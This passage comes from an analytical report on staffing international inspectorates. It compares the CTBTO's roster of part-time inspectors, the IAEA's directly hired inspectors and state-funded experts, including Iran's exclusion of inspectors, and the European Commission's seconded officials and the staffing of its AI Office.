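The best argument for a roster is that inspections would be rare. North Korea has announced six nuclear tests since 2006, the last in 2017. Even if the treaty had been in force and North Korea had belonged to it, a full-time inspectorate would have spent most of those years waiting. The OPCW can keep its inspectors busy with routine visits to chemical plants, but the test-ban treaty has no routine inspections. Paying 40 specialists to wait would be expensive, and they would gradually fall behind in their fields.

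A seismologist on the roster spends her career recording and interpreting tremors, and her regular employer pays for her to keep up with new methods. The CTBTO can draw on that experience without having to develop it. The roster also lets it train far more people than it could afford to employ, with more than nine surrogates for each of the 25 professionals in the inspection division.

This works less well for skills that have few everyday uses. Inspectors would look for gases such as argon-37, which forms when neutrons from an underground explosion hit calcium in the surrounding rock. The CTBTO is still developing a system to measure it in the field, and few ordinary jobs would give anyone practice. Surrogates also get little practice at inspection itself. An OPCW inspector may negotiate access to dozens of sites in seven years, whereas a surrogate may take part in one large exercise in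 a decade. If the team in Namibia was no bigger than the treaty allows, it had room for only about one in six of the people on the roster at any one time.

### The dependence on governments and employers

A rostered inspector also depends on a government in ways that a directly hired one does not. Her government nominates her and can withdraw the nomination, so she could lose her place on the roster if it disliked her conduct on a mission. It may also run the laboratory or geological survey where she has her permanent job. The treaty bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states from the inspection team, but other governments may care about the result nearly as much.

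Her employer has some power too, even if it is a private company or a university. It would have to release her within days and do without her for up to 130 days if the Council extended the inspection. An employer who agreed to this in principle years earlier may be less willing when she is actually needed.

Information could leak as it could from UNSCOM, because rostered inspectors soon go home to colleagues who may work for their governments. The CTBTO could pay inspectors during a mission, as UNMOVIC did, and fairly cheaply, since a team of 40 would need salaries for only a few months. But a temporary salary would not change who employs them afterwards.

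The CTBTO's ability to staff an inspection depends less on the roster's total of 236 people than on how many are available in the scarcest speciality. The total is nearly six times the size of the largest team, but the CTBTO would have to leave out nationals of two states, anyone the inspected state had refused, trainees who were not ready and people who were unavailable. The remaining people might include plenty of seismologists but hardly anyone who could measure radioactive gases.

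The Protocol allows the Director-General to nominate staff members. They would be the natural core of a team otherwise made up of part-time inspectors, because they work on inspection methods every day and do not need another employer's permission to join an inspection. But under the seven-year limit, most of them would never have taken part in more than one large exercise.

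## The IAEA: employed inspectors and experts paid for by states

Unlike the CTBTO's surrogate inspectors, who have never carried out a real inspection, the IAEA's inspectors carry out inspections as their job. The system they work in covered 191 states by June 2025, according to the IAEA. The IAEA employs all of its inspectors and pays them out of its members' regular dues, but individual governments pay the salaries of several dozen specialists in the same department.

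### Who works in the Department of Safeguards

Three of the department's divisions, each covering part of the world, send out inspectors, and a separate office sends them to Iran. Other divisions analyse satellite images and states' declarations, look after the instruments, run the laboratories and work out how to inspect new kinds of facility. *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat*, a profile by the American nuclear security group NTI, gives about 730 staff for 2010, including about 245 full-time inspectors. The figures are old, but inspectors are probably still a minority.

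At a nuclear plant, inspectors count containers, measure the uranium or plutonium in them and compare the results with the plant's records. They also service the IAEA's cameras and take samples. After inspections, they join colleagues in a State Evaluation Group, which checks whether everything the department knows about a country fits that country's declarations. Because one inspector's impressions are only part of the evidence, a biased inspector can do less harm.

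Cost-free experts mostly work in the support divisions. Brookhaven National Laboratory's recruitment leaflet *International Atomic Energy Agency Cost Free Expert (CFE)* (2018) lists typical jobs: training inspectors to use radiation detectors, writing software that transmits pictures from remote cameras, developing statistical methods and interpreting satellite images.

The two groups differ in who pays them. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, the IAEA pays for inspections and inspectors' salaries only from its regular budget. IAEA officials explained that voluntary contributions are not guaranteed, so the agency cannot rely on them for its core work. Their reason concerns reliable funding rather than loyalty, but the rule also means that no single government pays an inspector. The American bar on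 cost-free experts serving as inspectors or managers has the same effect.

| | Inspector | Cost-free expert | Junior professional officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of salary | Regular budget | One sponsoring state, wholly or partly | One sponsoring state |
| Usual first term | Three years | Two years | Two years |
| Usual maximum | Seven years, longer by exception | Seven years | Two years |
| Can serve as an inspector? | Yes | No, but can join an inspection as a technical expert | No |

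### Becoming an inspector

An IAEA vacancy notice from April 2025, *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), offered a three-year contract. Applicants needed a relevant degree, at least five years' experience and some knowledge of how nuclear fuel is made and used. Practical experience in nuclear facilities was only "desirable". The IAEA evidently expects to teach new inspectors much of the job, and they train for six months before starting their duties, about twice as long as at the OPCW.

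Applications closed in June 2025 and the training ran from March to August 2026, so the IAEA had to wait at least 14 months for a working inspector. The six months of training also take up a sixth of the inspector's first contract. The time needed to recruit and train inspectors gives the IAEA a good reason to keep them.

The IAEA cannot provide all the training its inspectors need because it has no enrichment or reprocessing plants. *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*, from the United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory, covers 2021 to 2024 and describes courses on recognising signs of secret nuclear work, with visits to fuel plants and reactors. Former British diplomats teach senior inspectors to negotiate with uncooperative officials. Inspectors also learn to carry out unannounced visits at centrifuge plants in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. So even a body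 that hires all its own inspectors needs help from a few technically advanced states to keep those inspectors' skills current.

### The rotation policy and its exceptions

The vacancy notice makes appointments subject to the IAEA's rotation policy. Professional staff normally have to leave within seven years, as at the OPCW and the CTBTO. But the IAEA can give some of them long-term appointments, and it seems to use this exception much more freely than the OPCW uses its own.

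The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) suggests that many IAEA professionals stay much longer than an OPCW inspector can. In June 2025 the whole organisation had 1,136 regular professionals. It expected 360 of them to leave within seven years, 277 because they would reach retirement age and 83 because they were already on their final fixed-term contract. Under a strict seven-year limit, all 1,136 would have to leave in that time. The forecast omits people who will resign or whose contracts the IAEA will not renew, and some of the 277 may have joined late in their careers.

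Outside reviewers have criticised the IAEA's personnel practices. In 2005 GAO found that these practices were making it harder to recruit and keep critical safeguards staff, and urged the State Department to work with the IAEA to correct them. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit (2012) recommended more transparency about how the IAEA grants long-term appointments. Transparency matters for independence as well as fairness, because an inspector who hopes for a long-term appointment has a reason to please whoever decides, and may try to please everyone if the criteria are unknown.

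Long careers have a drawback too, because experienced people retire at around the same time. Thirty of the 78 IAEA professionals due to reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027 were in the Department of Safeguards. The British programme has helped the IAEA to build three-dimensional computer models of selected facilities, partly to preserve knowledge of them when staff leave.

A shortage of money has recently caused more staffing problems than rotation. Between June 2023 and June 2025, 249 regular professional staff left and the IAEA appointed only 175. Vacancies rose from 144 to 199, about 15 per cent of posts, because budget constraints delayed recruitment. Member states generally allow the regular budget to grow only with inflation, and sometimes by less. For 2023 the IAEA estimated that it needed a 9.9 per cent rise to keep up with prices, but they approved 4.9 per cent. Governments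 that want more inspections cannot simply pay for more inspectors, because the rule that protects inspectors from donors' influence also prevents donors from funding them.

### How a government pays for an expert

The United States set up the first national support programme for IAEA safeguards in 1977. Member states thought the IAEA should apply safeguards and leave research to them, so governments had to supply new equipment and methods. By 2004 the American programme had sponsored more than 170 cost-free experts.

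The Subgroup on Safeguards Technical Support, which decides on American sponsorship, divides state-funded experts into three types in its policy. A state pays Type A experts through the IAEA, Type B experts directly, and Type C experts through a mixture of the two. The United States usually sponsors Type A. The choice of type does not affect the cost, but every month Type B experts are reminded which government pays them.

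An appointment goes through these steps:

1. **Request.** The IAEA describes the job and its responsibilities on a standard form.
2. **Approval.** The Subgroup prefers technical work and discourages requests for administrators, whom it thinks the IAEA should provide itself.
3. **Recruitment.** The project office, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, advertises the post as well as approaching the national laboratories.
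4. **Work plan.** The IAEA official in charge of the task writes down what the expert is to do and sends the plan to the Americans.
5. **Reports.** Every three months the IAEA reports to the project office on the expert's tasks.
6. **Extension or departure.** The IAEA should ask for any extension beyond the usual two years at least eight months before the contract ends, so that the Subgroup can answer with six months to go.

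The quarterly reports are reasonable, since a government wants to know what it is paying for. But they are slightly awkward for an international official, because one member state learns what a member of the IAEA's staff is working on. The IAEA itself evaluates the expert's performance, using the same criteria as for regular staff.

The policy dates from 2004, but later documents describe much the same arrangement. The Brookhaven leaflet lists the same three types and two-year minimum, and adds that candidates must normally be American citizens. GAO reports that cost-free experts from all countries serve for one to seven years. British practice is similar. Britain funded a satellite imagery analyst for two years from January 2020, then extended the post by three years. It began funding a communications officer in March 2023 and a nuclear accounting specialist in February 2024. The Department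 of Safeguards chose all three.

The communications officer's job was to help with media work and draft public information, which does not require rare technical skills. The Subgroup would probably have discouraged the request. The job would also have been hard to justify as a very specialised function under the limits the UN adopted in 1997 for its own Secretariat. The American policy lists coping with budget constraints as one reason for providing cost-free experts, so states sometimes pay for ordinary work that the regular budget should cover.

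### Who the sponsors are

In 2022, voluntary contributions paid the salaries of 35 cost-free experts and 24 junior professional officers, young people whom governments fund to gain experience at the IAEA, in the safeguards programme. The count probably leaves out Type B experts, whose pay does not pass through the IAEA. If the safeguards department was still about the size it was in 2010, these 59 people made up less than a tenth of its staff.

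By early 2024, 23 countries and the European Commission had support programmes, which provide equipment, training and laboratory work as well as people. Five of them had accepted more than half of the 410 support tasks under way in 2022: the United States had 105, the European Commission 35, France 29, Britain 28 and Japan 26. Russia had 12, Brazil eight, South Africa five and China three.

Cash contributions were even more concentrated. The safeguards programme received $27.4 million in voluntary cash in 2022, and by GAO's figures $17.6 million of it, nearly two thirds, came from the United States. The IAEA has been trying to get support from more states. Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and Norway set up programmes between 2021 and 2023, the first new ones since 2013. These programmes make the IAEA less dependent on the United States, but because all three countries are rich, the group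 of sponsors is not much more representative.

### What the IAEA gains and what it risks

The IAEA's satellite imagery unit shows how well this arrangement can work. When the unit opened in 2001, the IAEA had little experience interpreting satellite images, so Britain provided an analyst who knew what nuclear facilities look like from above. The new unit would have struggled to train someone with that skill quickly. Nearly 20 years later, Britain was again paying for an imagery analyst, partly to maintain the unit's existing capacity. The first analyst's temporary post had helped create a lasting need for this expertise, and the IAEA's regular budget still did not fully cover it.

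A sponsor can also withdraw support. The United States was supporting up to 28 experts at a time by 1995, when the future of the programme's funding became uncertain. It deliberately reduced the number, and by 2004 it thought 12 to 15 about right. The Subgroup noted that it would reconsider this range if the programme's budget or the dollar-euro exchange rate changed. The notice period for extensions at least gives the IAEA some months to arrange a handover.

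Each departing expert takes knowledge with them, and some of it goes to a national laboratory, where it can be useful. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Meet the People of IAEA Safeguards* profiles a serving expert who came from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, after years of narrow technical work on radiation detectors. The expert describes learning at the IAEA how technical tools fit with policy and inspections. An engineer who returns with that experience will presumably design better instruments for inspectors. But the IAEA still has to replace the expert in Vienna, and the sponsoring country's laboratories gain an inside view of safeguards that most countries' laboratories never get.

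Sponsors influence the work mainly by choosing what to fund. The IAEA writes the requests with each government's interests and resources in mind, and may even name a preferred laboratory. A project that no rich state cares about can wait indefinitely without anybody rejecting it. This kind of influence is harder to detect than an expert taking instructions from home, and probably more common.

### Complaints about representation

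States regularly complain about who gets jobs at the IAEA. In 2023 its General Conference, where all members sit, asked for more staff from developing countries and from states with few or no nationals in the Secretariat, especially in senior posts. Two years later, people from developing countries made up 34.9 per cent of regular professional staff, up from 32.4 per cent, but 72 of the 180 member states were still unrepresented.

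The IAEA's Statute also calls for due regard to members' contributions, and by that measure different regions are under-represented. In June 2025 the Far East had 52 fewer staff than its share of the budget would suggest, and North America had 31 fewer. The United States can therefore claim to be under-represented even though it pays for more outside help than any other state. The official figures by nationality cover only people on the regular budget. If they included cost-free experts, North America's shortfall would probably look smaller.

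Sponsorship may also help some countries' nationals get regular jobs. In 2025, sixteen states had agreements to provide junior professional officers. Most were rich Western countries, but the group also included China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. A young engineer who has spent two years in Vienna at her government's expense will do better in a competition that attracts an average of 142 applicants.

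The IAEA has several protections against bias besides the inspectors' oath and the source of their pay. It sends some samples to outside laboratories, including Britain's AWE Aldermaston and several US Department of Energy laboratories, and compares results between laboratories. The OPCW takes much the same precaution. The IAEA has also tightened its contracts with consultants, of whom it had 280 in June 2025, after members worried about conflicts of interest and commercial advantage. Those worries could also apply to cost-free experts. The expert from Los Alamos works directly with companies that design new reactors and helps them plan for safeguards early, which can save them expensive changes later. Those companies' foreign competitors will want to be sure they get equally good advice.

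### Inspectors still have passports

None of these protections changes an inspector's nationality. In June 2025 the IAEA's regular professionals included seven Iranians and one Israeli. Iran seems very unlikely to admit an Israeli inspector to an enrichment plant, whoever paid the salary.

Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA needs a state's consent before it can send a particular inspector, a process called designation. The state can object when the IAEA first proposes someone or at any time afterwards, and the IAEA must then propose somebody else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states.

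This is a reasonable protection for a state that admits foreigners to its most sensitive plants, and it gives the IAEA's inspectors some legitimacy, since the host has agreed to each of them. But it also lets a state that wants weaker inspections reject the best inspectors while accepting the rest.

### Iran removes the experts

On 16 September 2023, Iran told the IAEA that it was withdrawing the designation of several experienced inspectors. It had removed another shortly before. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023), Rafael Grossi said Iran had excluded about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors designated for the country. The excluded inspectors had unique knowledge of enrichment technology and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants. Grossi conceded that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" the decision, but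 called it disproportionate and unprecedented.

Iran's foreign ministry explained it as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, The Jordan Times reported. The inspectors worked for the IAEA, and none of those governments could recall them. Their contracts were meant to separate them from national politics, but Iran still used them to retaliate against the four governments. Direct hire may make such treatment harder to justify, but it did not prevent it in this case.

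The effect on the inspections is difficult to measure. Two months later Grossi called the decision "a very serious blow" but said the IAEA was continuing its work, according to Newsday. He would not give names or exact numbers. He wanted Iran to reverse the decision, so he had an interest in making the loss sound serious. But his point that experienced replacements take a long time to prepare is convincing, because six months of basic training will not give anyone years of familiarity with Iran's centrifuge halls.

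Tenure limits make an inspectorate more vulnerable to this tactic. If most inspectors leave within seven years, only a few will ever know a complicated country well, and the country can remove much of that knowledge by rejecting those few. The IAEA's long-term appointments help somewhat by giving it more veterans to choose from, but they cannot help much if the state objects to the veterans.

### The papers from Fordow

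Iran objected to two more inspectors in 2025, this time for something they had done. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the two took part in an inspection at Fordow, one of Iran's enrichment plants, on 14 May. They used pages from a questionnaire in which Iran had described the facility, including parts of its interior. They should have left the pages at the IAEA's workplace in the plant afterwards, but they took them to Vienna.

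The IAEA noticed the mistake, returned the pages on 26 May and wrote to Iran the next day to express regret for the oversight. In June Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, including Fordow. On 14 August Iran told the IAEA that the inspectors had broken the safeguards agreement and that it objected to their continued designation. The IAEA called this unjustified, saying that the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that nobody had breached confidentiality.

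The IAEA was judging its own employees, but it had reported the mistake before the attacks, which would have been strange if the inspectors had been passing secrets to Israel. Even so, the incident understandably looked suspicious to Tehran, because inspectors had carried a description of an underground plant out of the country weeks before bombers attacked the plant. An inspectorate's work depends on trust, so mishandling papers through carelessness can do nearly as much damage as leaking them on purpose.

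### Accusations of spying

Iran's accusations went far beyond those two inspectors. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel began its attacks the next day. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

That month an adviser to the speaker of parliament claimed that Grossi had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists and that inspectors had spied on nuclear facilities, according to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025). Iran International reported that a senior member of parliament said "suspicious espionage chips" had turned up in inspectors' shoes. *Kayhan*, a newspaper close to the Supreme Leader, called the IAEA the eyes of America and Israel. In November 2026 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation,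 Mohammad Eslami, again accused Grossi of passing information to the country's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

The evidence for all this is weak. In June 2025 an Iranian outlet published documents that supposedly proved that Grossi had colluded with Israel. The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper and so not a disinterested judge, found that they were public records of his visits and routine correspondence with an Israeli diplomat, and that nothing in them showed that he had departed from neutrality. Still, Iran had every reason to publish the strongest evidence it had, and routine correspondence doesn't show collusion. In UNSCOM's case, by contrast, the American government confirmed part of what Iraq had alleged.

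Iraq's accusations were easier to believe because governments had lent and paid most of UNSCOM's inspectors. Iran made similar accusations against the IAEA, which employs its own inspectors, so direct hire evidently does not stop a hostile state from making them, though it may make other governments slower to believe them. The United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing for the IAEA's return when the Board discussed Iran in November 2026, but they had no reason to believe Iran, so the reactions of countries with no stake in the dispute would be a better test.

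A country's enemies can also learn a lot without recruiting an inspector. The IAEA sends confidential reports on Iran to its member states, including the United States. The Associated Press saw the report of 13 November 2026 on the day it went out, and Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) carried the details. These reports presumably leave out much of what inspectors see, but they show how much uranium Iran has and what the IAEA cannot find. No staffing policy can prevent this, because the IAEA is supposed to send the reports to member governments.

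According to the same article, Iran had also complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed the need for confidentiality. That complaint is more reasonable than the story about the shoes. Paying inspectors from the regular budget stops a government from controlling their salaries, but another government can still offer them a large reward for information.

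### Locked out

After the 2025 attacks, the IAEA and Iran discussed resuming inspections. In August 2025 Iran proposed that the IAEA request access to undamaged sites case by case. For damaged sites, Iran would first submit a report, and the two sides would then negotiate. The IAEA replied that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but that it was willing to discuss Iran's security concerns. They had not reached agreement when a second war began in February 2026, in which nuclear facilities were hit again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

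By November 2026 the IAEA had still not returned to the bombed sites. The only Iranian facility it had inspected since June 2025 was the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently in September 2026. The IAEA could not verify what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. By its own standards, it should check such material every month. It also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had been due to visit on the day the 2025 attacks began.

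Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board meeting on 19 November and said inspectors had long been ready to return. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that this reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran maintained that monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reports that Eslami rejected the demands again at the end of the month and called for condemnation of the strikes.

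A different way of employing inspectors probably would not have changed much of this. The war and Iran's response to it closed the sites, and inspectors lent by states would have had to leave too. But the IAEA now follows events at the bombed sites through commercial satellite images and public sources, so it relies more on imagery analysts, the kind of specialist Britain had been paying for. According to the IAEA's *September 2025 Board Report* (2025), donors were also covering €4.6 million of the €10.4 million a year that the agency spent on extra monitoring in Iran, and had by then pledged enough only until January 2026.

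Inspectors' knowledge of the Iranian sites is getting out of date. Those who knew the plants best last saw them before the bombing, and some will retire or reach the end of their contracts before anyone can go back. The recruits who started training in March 2026 will be a quarter of the way through their first contract by December, and none of them can have inspected an Iranian enrichment plant.

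## The European Commission: surveys of lent officials, and the staffing of its AI Office

The evidence on inspectors' loyalty so far has come from scandals, accusations and reasoning about incentives. More systematic evidence exists for the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), where political scientists have asked officials on loan how they see their role. The Commission investigates whether companies obey EU law, rather than inspecting weapons. Since August 2026 those companies have included the makers of the most advanced AI models, so some Commission staff already do work close to that of an AI inspector.

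### The rules for lent officials

The Commission calls the officials it borrows seconded national experts. Its *Rules on the secondment to the Commission of national experts* (2008) still apply, according to its *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2026). An expert must have worked for her employer for at least a year. Throughout the loan, the employer keeps her on its payroll and remains responsible for her pension and social security.

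The Commission usually adds an allowance for living costs. When the rules took effect in January 2009, this was €119.39 a day in Brussels, weekends included, or about €3,600 a month. Experts from more distant places received up to €674 more a month. Under the rules, none of this counts as pay, but an expert who receives it has some financial reason to please the Commission as well as her ministry.

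A first loan lasts between six months and two years. The Commission can extend it to four years in total, or to six in exceptional cases. An expert who has served four years or more must wait at least six years before a new loan, twice the gap the OPCW normally requires under its 2025 rehiring scheme.

Either the Commission or the employer can end the loan with three months' notice. In exceptional circumstances, the employer can recall the expert immediately if its "essential interests" require it. A government could therefore withdraw an official in the middle of a sensitive case. The Commission can also end the loan immediately if the expert or the employer breaks the rules.

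During the loan, the expert must serve only the EU's interests and may not seek or take instructions from anyone outside the Commission. She assists the Commission's own staff and cannot take on middle or senior management duties, even while her boss is away. She can go to outside meetings only as part of a delegation led by one of the Commission's own staff, or alone as an observer. A director-general, who heads a department, can make an exception after checking for conflicts of interest, but must give her written instructions on the position to take. She can never negotiate for the Commission on her own, and the Commission must approve the results of her work.

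On a visit to an AI company, then, a lent official could join the team but would not normally lead it. She would influence the findings mainly through her technical advice, and a colleague without her expertise might struggle to notice if that advice was slanted.

Under the conflict-of-interest rules, the department tells the expert and her employer what she will be doing before the loan starts, and both must confirm in writing that they know of no reason she should not do it. She cannot handle matters in which she has a family or financial interest, or keep investments in companies under the Commission's authority that might impair her independence. She must also declare her spouse's paid work. The employer's confirmation is probably the weakest of these protections, because a ministry that hoped to help a national company would be unlikely to say so.

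The Commission is much more wary of borrowing staff from companies than from governments. To keep private interests out, it normally requires experts to come from a public administration or an intergovernmental organisation. The head of personnel can admit people from other public bodies, non-profit universities and research organisations case by case. Experts from any other employer need an exception from the commissioner responsible for personnel. This makes sense for a regulator of companies, but an arms inspectorate inspects governments, so it has more reason to be wary of staff lent by them.

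Governments also control who applies. Candidates apply through their country's mission to the EU, and the Commission ignores applications that they or their employers send directly. It makes the final choice, but only among people governments have put forward.

### What lent officials say about their role

As early as 1970, a scholar named Coombes described these officials as highly conscious of their nationality and as Trojan horses for their governments. Jarle Trondal, a political scientist at the University of Agder in Norway, has tested this idea in several studies.

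Trondal (2007) used a survey and interviews to find out which roles national experts adopted in their work. They described several at once, chiefly those of a member of their Commission department, an independent expert and a servant of the EU as a whole. One factor that went with a stronger attachment to the EU role was what Trondal called re-socialisation, in which people gradually take on the outlook of their new workplace. Another of his studies found a similar mixture in how national experts behaved when making decisions, which he saw as a challenge to the Trojan horse theory.

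The main survey covered about 400 national experts. In *On Trojan Horses and Revolving Doors* (2015), Trondal, Murdoch and Geys predicted when a lent official might lose her independence and tested those predictions against the survey answers. They then looked at how the characteristics that went with reduced independence were distributed among the experts, and concluded that in practice these officials were "likely to be relatively independent" of their governments. This conclusion is partly an inference from the officials' characteristics, since nobody observed them at work or checked their correspondence with their ministries.

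*The Autonomy of National officials in the European Commission* (2015), by the same researchers, found that an official's independence depended partly on her home institution and country, how the Commission treated her, whom she was in contact with and what she wanted to do after her secondment. Much the same pressures might affect a lent inspector.

In *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence* (2015), Trondal, Murdoch and Geys report that officials were more attached to the Commission than one might expect, particularly when they felt it treated them like permanent staff. This result on treatment is the most useful for anyone designing an inspectorate, because an organisation can change how it treats officials but not where they come from. The cause might run the other way, though, because people who already like the Commission may be more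 likely to feel that it treats them fairly.

If equal treatment builds loyalty, some of the Commission's precautions could be partly self-defeating. Barring lent officials from management and from most solo missions limits the harm a disloyal official can do, but it also reminds loyal ones that they are not full colleagues.

Less reassuringly, Murdoch, Trondal and Geys found in *Representative bureaucracy* that national experts from countries that prefer stronger national powers over regulation and policy were more likely to see themselves as representing their government. They called this a "potential" for acting on those preferences, since experts who see themselves as representatives may not behave that way. But the finding suggests that loyalty comes under more strain when the sending government disagrees with the organisation.

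National experts also differed from the EU's population in their backgrounds, but background seems to be a secondary influence on how people see their job. *Representative Bureaucracy and the Role of Expertise in Politics* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) found that organisational affiliation was the main explanation for whether national experts saw themselves as experts. Apart from education, demographic characteristics mattered less. This fits Trondal's earlier finding about re-socialisation, although the studies overlap in authors and subjects, so they are not fully independent.

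### How far the surveys apply to inspectors

The surveys' basic weakness is that they rely on what officials say about themselves. An official who secretly sends drafts to her ministry has good reason to describe herself as loyal to the EU. Others may sincerely but wrongly believe they are impartial. A survey can identify officials who openly regard themselves as national representatives, but these are probably the least worrying, since their superiors can easily find out about their loyalties.

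Selection is another problem, because people who apply to spend years in Brussels probably like the EU more than the average civil servant does, and their governments have already chosen whom to put forward. They may therefore have been attached to the Commission before they arrived. Researchers would have to question the same people before, during and after the loan to separate this earlier attachment from the effect of working there.

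The main survey also covered only lent officials, so it offers no comparison with permanent ones. Permanent officials also have nationalities, friends in their home capitals and perhaps hopes of a political career there. If they had answered the same questions similarly, the case against secondment would look weak, but if they had proved far more independent, the description of lent officials as "relatively independent" would be less reassuring.

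A survey of officials' attitudes during the loan also does not show what they do with their knowledge after they go home. The rules require them to remain loyal and discreet, but the Commission also wants them to take a good deal of knowledge home. It describes the exchange of experience and knowledge of EU policies as highly desirable, and when it decides whether an expert can attend a training course, it may consider how the course would help her after her return. This makes sense for the EU because national administrations apply most of its laws, and they do it better when they understand them. But a weapons inspector who went home with a detailed understanding of another country's factories would be a security problem.

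Political stakes are usually lower at the Commission as well. Member states quarrel about subsidies, fishing and product standards, but they are partners who accept a common court. An official who leaks a draft might give her government an advantage in a negotiation. By contrast, two of the governments that lent inspectors for Iraq bombed the country in December 1998.

The surveys therefore probably overstate how independent lent inspectors would be when facing a rival state, although nobody knows by how much. The closest parallel is the finding about countries that favour national powers, whose governments' goals differ from the Commission's, but that disagreement is mild compared with the one between, say, the United States and Iran. The surveys also do not show whether a rival state would believe that an inspector was loyal.

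The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, would be a better test of loyalty, because foreign ministries train their diplomats to represent a national position and many will return to a ministry with strong views on the subjects they handled in Brussels. The results for Commission officials, many of whom work on less nationally sensitive subjects, may not hold for these diplomats. The service borrows experts under rules similar to the Commission's. According to EEAS (2014), they come from member states' administrations and international organisations, and from non-EU administrations only in exceptional cases, with special authorisation and a check for conflicts of interest.

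### Who works in the AI Office

The Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to apply the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents from the makers of advanced models, request access to the models and test them. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) explains in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It can also interview company staff during investigations, according to McNeil (2026) in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

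Euronews (2025) reported that the Office had 100 staff in May 2025 and planned to have 140 full-time positions filled by the end of that year. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives a figure of 125 for late 2025, somewhat short of that target. By the following summer, the Office had more than 140 staff. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that over 40 of them worked in the safety unit and that most of these had technical backgrounds.

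Other counts of the safety unit are similar. Stan put it at 36 people in July 2026, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a *New York Times* figure of about 40 from late September. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, which share the work of enforcing the Act, had 71 people in total in summer 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The rest of the Office does other work, such as supporting research and robotics.

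These totals do not separate permanent officials, whose jobs have no end date, from temporary staff, contract staff and national experts. The Office's vacancy notices give some idea of how it finds specialists. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 contract posts in the two enforcement units during 2027, if the budget allows. The posts are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The technology specialists will test models and investigate possible breaches of the Act, sometimes jointly with member states. They will officially be "contract staff for auxiliary tasks", although their work is central to a regulator.

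The Office has also at least tried to borrow officials. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2024) advertised a post, initially for one year, in what is now the regulation and compliance unit.

| | Contract staff | Seconded national experts |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the salary? | Commission | Home employer |
| First term | One year | Six months to two years |
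| Maximum | Six years | Four years, exceptionally six |
| Who can apply? | EU citizens, who must pass a test | Mainly public employees put forward by their governments |
| Can they come from a company? | Yes, if they leave it | Only by special exception |

The contract posts are subject to conflict-of-interest rules, which the call mentions but does not spell out. These rules matter a great deal because the people who best understand how companies train AI models have often worked for those companies. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the safety unit's early recruits included one from Google and others from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. A former employee may still own shares in a company she now supervises, have friends there, or want to return.

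Lent officials have a different conflict of interest. Suppose the Office investigated Mistral, a French AI company, using a specialist lent by a French ministry. The ministry might well want its national champion to succeed, and the ban on outside instructions would do little to reassure Mistral's competitors.

### How much the contracts explain

The AI Office has had trouble filling technical and senior posts, although it recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024 and eventually exceeded its target of 140 staff. Applications for the job of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but that post and the head of the safety unit were both still vacant in September 2025. By late July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

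Pay is the most common explanation. In 2025 the Office advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000. According to a European Commission notice, staff pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and some also receive an allowance for living abroad. These salaries are good by academic standards, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. The Commission's fixed pay scales leave it little room to offer more to a candidate it badly wants.

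The type of contract is only part of this problem, because permanent officials are on fixed scales as well. Public employers can sometimes compete, however. The UK's AI Security Institute, also a government body, can pay more than normal civil service rates. In August 2025 it had about 250 employees, around 90 of them technical, and at least two people had moved there from the AI Office that year. Pay was not its only advantage, since it also had a larger budget and could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

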